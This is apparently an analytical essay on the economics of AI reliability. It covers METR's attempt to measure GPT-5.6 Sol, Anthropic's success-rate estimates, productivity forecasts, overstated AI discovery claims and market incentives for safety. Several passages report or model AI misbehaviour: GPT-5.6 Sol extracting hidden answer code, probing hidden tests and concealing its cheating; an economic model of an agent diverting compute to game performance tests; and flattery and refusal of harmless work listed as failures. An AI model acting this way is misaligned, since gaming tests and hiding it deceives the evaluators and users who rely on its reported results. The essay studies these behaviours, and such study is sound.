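Less checking can also leave more failures undetected. If the user cuts checking from two hours to half an hour and *u* rises from 0.05 to 0.2 as a result, the saving is 0.7 hours instead of 1.6. The user gets the full benefit of less checking only if the agent's work needs less checking.

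### When a model cheats on the test

A model's success rate is hard to measure if the model cheats. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

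METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate versions of its work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

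| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

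The estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on how cheating is scored, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as success may overstate how useful the model is, since a customer's project usually has no hidden answer to extract. Counting it as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means, but the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated could give its honest ability if it cheated at random. If it cheated mostly on tasks it found difficult, the remaining tasks are too easy and the estimate of 71 hours is too high.

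Training that stopped the cheating could therefore lengthen the measured horizon without making the model more capable. Nobody has tested this by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without such training. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so an employer might see more or less cheating than METR did.

If a user accepted the cheated work, the failure would go undetected. METR noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which would make undetected failures more common. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice anything worse. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. In the formula, detected failures can fall because either *p* or *u* has risen.

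OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change any of its conclusions because of the review.

### How often Claude succeeds in ordinary use

Anthropic has estimated success rates from its customers' work instead of a fixed test. The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of a million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data come from one week in November 2025.

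Claude itself read each anonymised transcript and estimated how long a person would have needed alone, how long the person needed with Claude, and whether Claude had succeeded. It estimated that the average Claude.ai task would have taken 3.1 hours alone and took about 15 minutes with Claude, which is twelve times as fast. It judged 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records successful.

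Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks. In the API data its success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai the rate fell more slowly, and extrapolating the fitted line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that this is because conversation breaks a long task into smaller steps and lets the user correct Claude along the way. An API record contains a single request and answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a mistake that Claude corrected in the next answer would still count as a failure.

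These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's horizons, because METR assigns the tasks, while Claude's users choose their own. People may not give Claude tasks they expect it to fail at, so the observed success rate is probably higher than it would be for work in general. A better model might not raise the observed rate, because users could respond by bringing harder problems.

The success rate also depends on the user. Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition of its index that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points between users doing the same kind of task, and 4 points after further adjustments, including for country and choice of model. Longer-term users may have learned to give better instructions. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude within six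 months, which would produce a gap even if nobody learned anything.

### Hulten's theorem and a low estimate

A saving on one task affects the whole economy in proportion to how much of the economy that task makes up. This is the idea behind Hulten's theorem, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{aggregate gain} = \text{affected share of the economy} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If an economy spends 5% of its income on tasks that AI makes 20% cheaper, it can produce the same output for 1% less. Its total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by about 1%.

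The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which gives one of the lowest well-known estimates of AI's effect. In an article for Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within ten years. He put the average gain on those tasks at about 14%, based on existing studies of businesses that use generative AI. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.64%. Acemoglu reports 0.66%, presumably because he used unrounded figures.

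Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper, stressed that his estimate was a total over ten years, not a yearly rate. The draft's estimate was 0.71%, or about 0.07% a year, and it fell to 0.55% once Acemoglu allowed for tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. In the delegation formula, these tasks have a high checking cost and a high chance of undetected failure.

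Both parts of Hulten's formula depend on reliability. An employer will hand over the four-hour task if doing so saves 1.6 hours, but probably won't if it saves only 0.1 hours. Agents that needed less checking would therefore increase both the saving on tasks that people already delegate and the share of the economy where delegating is worthwhile. In medicine, for example, Acemoglu thinks AI could help doctors with diagnosis and prescribing, but that this "requires much more reliable AI models".

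The affected share is hard to measure, because the number of tasks that people bring to an AI system can misrepresent how much of their job it affects. Appel and colleagues found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. They then weighted each task by the time it takes and by Claude's success rate. This raised the share for data entry workers. People had used Claude for only two of the occupation's nine tasks, but one of those, reading and entering data, takes up most of the workday, and Claude usually succeeds at it. The share fell for microbiologists because people had used Claude for half of their tasks, but not for the laboratory work that takes the most time.

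Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works well for small changes. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for 8% of the economy nine times as fast. Their cost falls by 89%, so the formula above gives a gain of about 7%. Economists often use the logarithm of the speed-up instead of the percentage saved, which makes almost no difference for small changes. Here the logarithm gives 18%, because using it assumes people will do far more of a task once it becomes much cheaper.

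### Anthropic's estimate, with and without failures

Appel and colleagues estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, for ten years. They assumed that people across the economy would use Claude as its users did in late 2025, with the models of the time. They then made two corrections, multiplying the time saved on each kind of task by Claude's success rate and allowing for bottlenecks within each occupation.

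| Added to yearly growth in labour productivity (percentage points) | Claude.ai data | API data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Corrected for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Corrected for bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Corrected for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even one extra percentage point of productivity growth would be a large gain. If it lasted ten years, productivity would grow as fast as it did in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Appel and colleagues.

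The correction for bottlenecks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose a teacher spends half her time planning lessons and half in the classroom, and AI makes planning 12 times as fast. The uncorrected estimate uses a σ of 1, which means she would still spend half her time planning, produce 12 times as many plans and be 3.5 times as productive overall. The corrected figures in the table use a σ of 0.5, which gives the same formula as for the partly accelerated research project described earlier, and she would be 1.8 times as productive.

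Appel and colleagues also tried a σ of 1.5, which assumes that workers can concentrate on the tasks AI does best. This raised the estimated gain, before correcting for failures, to between 2.2 and 2.6 percentage points a year. The estimate therefore depends as much on the assumed σ as on anything they measured.

The value of σ also affects how much reliability matters. If Claude succeeds at two-thirds of the teacher's planning tasks, correcting for failures reduces the speed-up from 12 times to about 5. If σ is 1, her overall productivity falls from 3.5 to 2.3 times its old level. If σ is 0.5, it falls only from 1.8 to 1.7 times, because the hours in the classroom already limit what she can gain. Similarly, failures in the table lower annual growth by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points without the correction for bottlenecks, but by only about 0.1 points with it.

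These differences give a rough idea of how much economic growth better alignment could add by making Claude succeed more often at the tasks people already give it. The estimate overstates this benefit, because many failures come from a lack of ability rather than poor alignment. But it leaves out the benefits of fewer costly errors and of using AI for work that people don't yet trust it with.

Multiplying the time saved by the success rate ignores the time spent on failed attempts and any damage they cause. For the four-hour task in the delegation formula, this method would multiply the 3.5 hours that a success saves by 0.6, giving 2.1 hours instead of 1.6. If checking took two hours, it would give 1.2 hours instead of 0.1. The error is therefore largest when the work is hard to check. Appel and colleagues point out that multiplying by the success rate makes sense if workers use AI only for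 the parts of a task where it works. But workers would have to know in advance which parts those are, and the consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment did not.

Another problem is that Claude estimated both the time it saved and its own success. Appel and colleagues report that its time estimates correlate with the time people spend on software tasks, and they checked its other judgements against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. They claim only that the measures are directionally correct. A correlation can show that Claude's estimates are higher for longer tasks, but it would be just as strong if every estimate were three times too high. None of the randomised trials described earlier found people working even twice as fast with AI. People do bring Claude the tasks it is best at, so the true speedup could be well above the trials' results and still far below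 a factor of 12.

Claude probably also judges some undetected failures to be successes, so some of the *u* in the delegation formula would be counted as *p*. A transcript can show that a user thanked Claude for a spreadsheet, but not that the user found a wrong total in it a week later.

The total also depends on which tasks the researchers include. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced their earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. They call this increase mechanical because it comes from adding many more tasks, not from evidence that Claude works better.

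### Comparing the estimates

In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh compares Acemoglu's estimate with two much higher ones. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise the world's GDP by 7%, or $7 trillion, over ten years. The consultancy McKinsey's figure was $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. Goldman's numbers imply a world economy of about $100 trillion, so McKinsey's range would be 17% to 26% of world GDP. Both forecasts date from 2023, before companies had agents that could do long tasks.

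| Estimate | What it measures | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | under 0.66% |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP | 7% |
| Appel and colleagues, corrected for failures and bottlenecks | US labour productivity | about 6% to 8% |
| Appel and colleagues, corrected for failures only | US labour productivity | about 10% to 13% |
| Appel and colleagues, uncorrected | US labour productivity | about 20% |

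The rows measure different things, but this explains only a small part of the gap. When total factor productivity rises, firms usually invest more, so labour productivity rises further. If workers receive 60% of national income, Acemoglu's 0.66% rise in total factor productivity implies, in a standard growth model, a rise in labour productivity of about 1.1% over ten years, or 0.1 percentage points a year. Even the lowest estimate from Appel and colleagues is more than five times as large.

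Most of the disagreement is about how much time AI saves on a task. By Appel and colleagues' method, a ninefold speed-up on tasks worth less than a tenth of all wages would be enough to add 1.8 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's share of 4.6% isn't very far below that, but his gain per task is only 14%. That gain is better measured than the ninefold speed-up because it comes from studies of people at work. But those studies tested older systems, so it may be too low for the agents of late 2026.

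All the estimates based on Hulten's theorem count savings on work people already do. They leave out entirely new products and the long-term effects of scientific discoveries. These could eventually matter more than faster office work, but the delays in testing and experiments described earlier make it hard to say when.

### What the productivity figures for 2026 show

American labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that it would rise by 3.6% in a year at that pace. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output from businesses outside farming grew by an annualised 3.7%, while hours worked rose by only 0.1%. This looks like what we would expect if AI were making people more productive.

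A single quarter is weak evidence, though, because the figures often swing widely. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* gave this warning about the third quarter of 2025, when productivity grew at a rate of 4.9%. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

The Tribune also reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is within the range that Appel and colleagues found after both corrections, but AI can't explain all of it, because the period begins almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was also slightly below the average since 2019, although businesses were using far more AI than before. Haver Analytics describes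 growth since late 2022 as generally firm, which fits the timing of ChatGPT's release better but doesn't show what caused it.

The government may still revise the 3.6% figure upwards. It published the figure on 5 November, and three weeks later it raised its estimate of GDP growth in the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the revision to higher consumer spending and to business investment, mostly related to AI. Quarterly GDP growth is also volatile. It fell from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2% in the fourth, according to a chart published with Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

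Spending on AI is also different from the benefit of using it, since building a data centre adds to GDP before the centre saves anyone time. Business spending on equipment grew at an annualised rate of 21.8% in the third quarter, and workers with more equipment usually produce more per hour even if the technology is no better. Total factor productivity is a better measure of that benefit because it adjusts for the extra capital.

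The gains haven't gone mainly to workers so far. Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose 1.0% over the year, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

If Acemoglu is right, AI adds about a tenth of a point to yearly growth, which is too little to see in figures this noisy. A full extra point should eventually be visible, since it would raise growth from the recent 2.2% to more than 3%. The year to the third quarter of 2026 showed no such rise. That does not rule out the higher estimates, because they are averages over ten years and companies may need several years to reorganise their work around AI.

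## How benefits come to be overstated or understated

Economists build growth forecasts from studies of particular tasks and firms, so a mistake in one study can end up in an estimate for a whole country. Some mistakes make AI look more useful than it is, and others hide real benefits. Researchers can also measure a benefit correctly but wrongly credit it to alignment.

### The MIT paper on materials discovery

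In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper in which he claimed to have measured the effects of introducing an AI tool for materials research at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder reports that teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, he put the productivity gain for the top tenth of scientists at 81%.

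Economists had good reasons to welcome such a result. Most studies of AI in science measure time saved or papers published, but this one seemed to trace the benefit through to patents and products inside a working company. Even Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of growth from AI is among the lowest, called it "fantastic", according to Evotek. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited it.

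A programmer with a degree in materials science helped expose the problem by asking MIT professors how the tool worked and how anyone had measured its effect on innovation, according to ITC.ua's *Not sure about the veracity*. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, it said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whose help Toner-Rodgers had acknowledged in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the findings. The site that hosted the paper then removed it. An editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025) attributes the removal to doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements.

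MIT has not explained what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy law and its own policy. Outsiders therefore don't know whether someone invented the data, altered them or could not show where they came from. The 44% figure no longer counts as evidence, but that doesn't show that AI is useless for finding materials.

One such study can greatly change an average. A forecaster who averaged gains of 5%, 8%, 11% and 44% would get 17%, or 8% without the last study. Readers can check a paper's statistics, but someone independent has to see the underlying records or confirm them with the company to find out whether they are real.

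### Old answers announced as new ones

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, restated this as GPT-5 having found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Thomas Bloom, whose online catalogue lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted it. Slashdot quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" in the catalogue means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

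Olson wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. This understates what the model did, because Bloom had spent more than two years cataloguing these problems without coming across the papers it found. Finding a forgotten proof can save a mathematician months of work, but it was a mistake to describe a good literature search as new mathematics.

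Other people soon made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced an AI solution to Problem 333 on Christmas morning. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that it was the second time he had made this mistake. In January 2026, he and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

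A test by a team led by Google DeepMind suggests how often such mix-ups could happen. The team used Gemini to go through 700 of the problems marked as open on Bloom's site. Gemini solved four and found old solutions to nine more. The team counted the two groups separately, but announcing all 13 as discoveries would have more than tripled the true number.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced a disproof of another Erdős conjecture. It published supporting remarks from mathematicians with the announcement, and *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that Bloom was one of them.

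### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

A literature search cannot find unpublished work, so it cannot prove that a discovery is new. In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look.

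One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports. It claimed that the wider system, which includes the repeats and a second protein, was new. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

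Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. By his account in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript with Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists could not access them.

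Both sides can be right about whether the finding was new, because Anthropic says that nobody had published it and Mestre says that he had made it but not published it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, supports Mestre, saying that the two had discussed these systems for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

There is less evidence on whether Claude found the system independently. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. The scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but have not published their exact prompts. Mestre also found it striking that the agents had analysed the same 2022 dataset of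 viral RNA as his team, although he accepts that coincidences happen.

Anthropic could settle much of this by releasing the prompts and the agents' logs. It could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his findings about the repeats. If that model found the system, his drafts were not necessary. If it failed, that might only be because an older model is less capable.

The value of the discovery depends on how soon someone else would have published it. If Mestre's paper would have come out a year later, the agents brought the finding forward by a year. That may be worth a good deal, but much less than a finding that nobody else was close to making. The dispute also does harm, whoever is right. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models, and Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects many scientists to hesitate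 before giving unpublished results to such tools.

### Gains that come from somewhere else

Even when a result is new, it can be hard to tell what produced it. The enzyme search used about 20,000 hours of agent time (950 agents for 21 hours each). Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, and said he expected more discoveries from any such group with plenty of computing power and the best models. A less well-aligned model might have found the same pattern with the same people and computing power.

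Better tools can also account for a gain. Luebbert and her team asked several research agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the team added a retrieval program that follows fixed rules. Only the tool had changed, but someone comparing the agents before and after could easily have concluded that the models had become better at following instructions.

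The choice of baseline can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 22% to 35% of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms made and tested the proteins. This is good evidence that the designs work. But the typical rate comes from other projects, which may have had harder targets and older software. To measure what Claude added, Anthropic would have to give human designers the same targets, software and number of attempts.

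Human labour is easy to overlook because it often goes unrecorded. Price would give each AI proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until the argument looked workable. He can't verify the final proofs himself, so Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could. Anyone who compared a single answer from an old model with a proof that had been through this process would credit the new model with the work of several people.

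Comparing two versions of a model that differ only in alignment training would avoid these mistakes. The test should also vary the tools, because better tools and better alignment can fix the same errors. The figures below are invented and show the share of datasets an agent assembles correctly.

| Model | General web tools | Dedicated retrieval tool |
|---|---|---|
| Less aligned | 60% | 96% |
| Better aligned | 72% | 98% |

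A laboratory that improved its model's alignment and added a retrieval tool at the same time would see its success rate rise by 38 percentage points. Alignment would have added 12 points without the tool, but it adds only two once the tool is in place. A developer who credited all 38 points to alignment would greatly overstate its benefit, which depends on the tools the customer already has.

### Which results reach the public

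Researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and this can bias a whole literature even if every study in it is honest. Suppose an assistant really saves 10% of working time, and many teams run small trials with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A trial would have to find a saving of nearly 20% for its result to be statistically significant. Only about one in six would find that much, and those would report an average saving of about 25%. If the other teams never published, readers would think the assistant two and a half times as useful as it is.

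A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can test for missing results by comparing small trials with large ones. The true effect should be much the same in both, so if the small trials show much bigger gains, some disappointing ones are probably missing. The test works poorly when studies measure different things, as studies of coding assistants do.

Funding could bias results too, though the studies that Imas summarises allow only an informal comparison. The original trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which GitHub employees co-wrote, found that developers finished a task 55.8% faster. Google's evaluation of its own coding tools found a 21% saving in time. METR, which sells no coding tools, found a slowdown. But business-school researchers who studied Copilot's 2021 launch found 37% to 55% more commits in the programming languages that Copilot supported than in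 those it did not.

These results don't show a clear gap between companies and outsiders. The studies also differ in more than funding, since developers in the first Copilot trial did a small, self-contained task, while METR's developers worked on huge projects they already knew. A better comparison would have a company and an independent team run the same trial.

A researcher can also choose which result to put in the headline. Imas describes three trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more pull requests and ran 38% more builds, which are attempts to turn code into a working program, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. If 80% had succeeded before, the number of successful builds would have risen by only 29%.

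Companies can avoid part of this problem by reporting their failures. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Because the team gave the total, readers can see that the agent failed on more than 97% of them.

### Benefits that studies miss

Studies often understate what AI can do because the models are old by the time the results appear. Wan and colleagues published their evaluation in 2026, but the ten models they compared included GPT-4.1 and o3, and they left out some frontier models because they were too expensive. Their simulated workers also had a chatbot rather than an agent. At the yearly rate of improvement that Merali estimated, a job that took 100 minutes with a two-year-old model would take about 85 with a new one.

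Short trials can miss benefits that take years to appear. Imas summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read every scan. Early results from 80,033 women, published in 2023, showed 44% less reading work and a similar rate of cancer detection. In the full 2026 results, which covered 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, without raising the rate of false alarms.

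The most useful measure, the number of cancers that doctors found between screenings, took the longest to collect. Screening may have missed these cancers. The number fell from 93 to 82, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Even if the benefit is real, it is little evidence about alignment, as with protein models.

Companies also need time to adapt. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology can at first lower measured productivity, because firms spend time on training and reorganisation that official statistics don't count as output. According to Imas, they estimate that counting such hidden investment in software and computer hardware puts total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level. In a study of more than 12,000 European firms, AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and the gain was larger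 in firms that spent more on training. A trial that gives people a new tool for a month would miss most of the effects of this adaptation.

A short trial can also make AI look too good, because serious failures may be too rare to show up in it. If an agent destroys important data once in every 1,000 tasks on average, there is an 89% chance that this won't happen in a trial with 120 AI-assisted tasks. The trial would then overstate the benefit of that agent and understate the value of a better-aligned one.

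A trial can understate the benefits of AI when some people decline to take part, as METR found when developers refused to work without it. Unusually good conditions can have the opposite effect. Imas points out that researchers often train participants and tell them to use the tool, while many workers have to learn it on their own.

Economic statistics leave out some benefits because they record what people pay for a service, not what it is worth to them. If someone would pay $50 a month for an assistant that costs $20, the remaining $30 is consumer surplus, which GDP does not include. If competition then cuts the price to $10, the user gains another $10 and measured spending falls.

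Common measures such as average quality can understate how much readers gain from a larger supply of books, because readers don't have to buy an average book. Imas cites a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. But the top 1,000 new books each month in a category were better than before, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that consumer surplus could eventually rise by 25% to 50%.

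Drawbacks that aren't measured can offset some of these benefits. Bloom complains about AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Other mathematicians spend time deciding whether to read them, and no statistic subtracts that time from the benefits.

### A check for each error

| Error | Usual effect on the estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable data | Too high or too low | Have an outsider inspect the original records |
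| Novelty claimed too soon | Too high | Search the literature and ask specialists about unpublished work |
| Misattribution | Too high for alignment, too low for tools and people | Change only the alignment training |
| Selective reporting | Too high | Register the trial in advance and count every attempt |
| Old models | Too low | Repeat the same tasks with a current model |
| Short trials | Too low for slow benefits, too high if failures are rare | Follow people for longer and record rare failures |
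| Missing enthusiasts | Too low | Record who declines and which tasks they hold back |
| Unpriced benefits | Too low | Find out how much money people would want to give up the service |

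## Whether markets pay for alignment

A company has a commercial reason to pay for alignment only if some of the benefits increase its revenue. The optimistic argument is that customers won't keep paying for a system that ignores their instructions, so developers have to align their products to make a profit, and the profit pays for more alignment work. The best example is RLHF, a safety technique that companies adopted because it improved their products.

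The argument that markets pay for alignment is convincing for failures that customers notice and whose costs they bear, but much weaker for costs that fall on other people. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $3 a month per customer, save each customer $2 and save other people $10. The safeguard is worth four times its cost, but no customer would pay more than $2 for it, so the developer would lose at least $1 a month on each one.

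| Failure | Would the buyer notice it in a short trial? | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a clear request | Yes | The buyer |
| Refusing harmless work | Yes | The buyer |
| Putting a plausible wrong number in a report | Rarely | The buyer, later, and anyone who relies on the report |
| Flattering the user | Rarely, and some users like it | The user and people around them |
| Writing a fake paper on request | Yes, but this buyer wants it | Other scientists |
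| Breaking into another company's systems | Almost never | The other company |

Commercial pressure should do the most to reduce the failures in the first two rows, and it can make those in the last two worse. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests mostly protects third parties, but its false alarms annoy customers and give them a reason to prefer a developer with looser filters.

Harm to others can still cost a company money through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. How much a company spends on safety depends on who pays these costs and how its competitors behave.

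### One provider and its competing clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. The companies make their decisions in this order:

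1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

Before the fee, each sale costs an agency

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

*a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent. *k* is the amount of the agency's own safety data, and *n* is the amount of the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to the agency's business. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's own. The exponent β sets how fast the cost falls as the data grows. If β is 1, doubling the effective amount of data halves the cost of preventable accidents.

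The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency profits from those customers, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. With four agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, the formulas imply that the agencies aim for 41% more effective data than would maximise industry profit.

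This doesn't mean they spend too much for society's good, because consumers also gain when lower costs reduce prices. If we add their gains to the industry's profit, the best amount of data in the same example is 50% above the profit-maximising level, so the four agencies invest slightly too little. They would invest too much by this standard only if there were at least eight of them. The standard leaves out any direct harm to consumers from accidents.

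The provider may also invest too little because it has to pay for safety training before negotiating the fees, and may then capture only part of the savings. Suppose extra training would cost it $3 million and save each of the four agencies $1 million. If the provider can capture only half of that $4 million, it loses $1 million. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but each negotiates separately.

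As long as the agencies add their own data, they make up for the provider's shortfall, so the chatbots are no less safe. But four companies then pay for work that one could have done for all of them. If the provider does all the safety training, a shortfall makes the chatbots less safe.

Tsoy finds that making the provider liable for part of the existing penalties would change only its fees, because it would pass the cost on. Larger fines would increase safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. Minimum safety standards would increase it too, but very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

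The model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data, on the assumption that the agencies bear the resulting losses. A travel agency can lose a customer's goodwill, but it could never cover the damage from a pandemic, so the risk of one would hardly affect its spending.

### An agent with an unauthorised task

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models harm that spreads from one firm to others. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent can use it for work the owner wants, such as building software, or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without building the software properly. The owner knows this but cannot directly control how the agent uses it.

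The agent's objective is the firm's expected profit plus a score from the unauthorised task. If it diverts any capacity, it does so up to the point where

$$m(X)\,\Pi_a = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit. Π<sub>a</sub> is the profit from another unit of useful work, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that firms expect to keep when agents across the economy divert a total of *X*. The right side is the gain in score from diverting that unit, which shrinks as the amount already diverted, *b*, grows. ψ is the weight on the score, and *b*<sub>0</sub> sets how quickly the gain shrinks.

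The agent diverts nothing if the first diverted unit would cost more in profit than it gained in score. An agent with a misaligned objective can therefore behave well as long as useful work pays enough.

Prices discourage diversion because useful work becomes more valuable when there is less of it. Suppose every agent diverts half of its capacity. Firms then need fewer engineers, and wages fall until all the engineers have jobs again. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable. In one of Pinter's illustrations, output and wages fall by 13%, while the profit from another unit of useful work rises by 74%. If wages stayed the same, that profit would rise by only 59%.

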